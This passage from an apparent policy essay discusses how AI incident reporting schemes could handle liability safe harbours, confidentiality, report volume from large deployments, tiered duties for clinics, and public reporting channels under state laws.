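IAPS's 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's more cautious plan is to pilot such arrangements first. An overly broad safe harbour would let a vendor report a known fault and then leave it unfixed without consequences. A narrower one would stop anyone from using the report itself in court, but patients could still sue using their medical records, and regulators could still punish a failure to fix the fault. Even that would not reassure everyone,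 because a report can lead a lawyer to the right records.

Secrecy offers some protection too, but it leaves other deployers less informed about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary must be anonymised and leave out trade secrets. If the summary said only that the state had reviewed three incidents, a clinic could not tell whether its own tool was involved. Regulators could keep the reporter's name confidential and still publish the product, the version and the fault, which other users need to know.

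The remaining objection is that wider duties would bury regulators in trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this problem inside companies, where staff already have to sort through many automatic alerts. A chatbot that gives 100 dangerous answers a day would generate 36,500 reports a year if its operator had to file each one separately, and regulators could easily overlook the few reports from small clinics.

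Regulators could avoid this by setting different reporting requirements for large and small deployments. A large service could submit a quarterly table of its harm rates, exposure and case definitions, and file individual reports only for deaths, serious injuries and new kinds of failure. A clinic could send short descriptions of individual cases and report its total use every year, even if it had no cases.

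Schemes in other fields also combine different kinds of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory reports above a threshold can work alongside voluntary ones. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed adding a channel for reports from the public, as well as an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

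All three state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else, so a nurse who reported a dangerous fault there would have no assurance that anyone would read the report.
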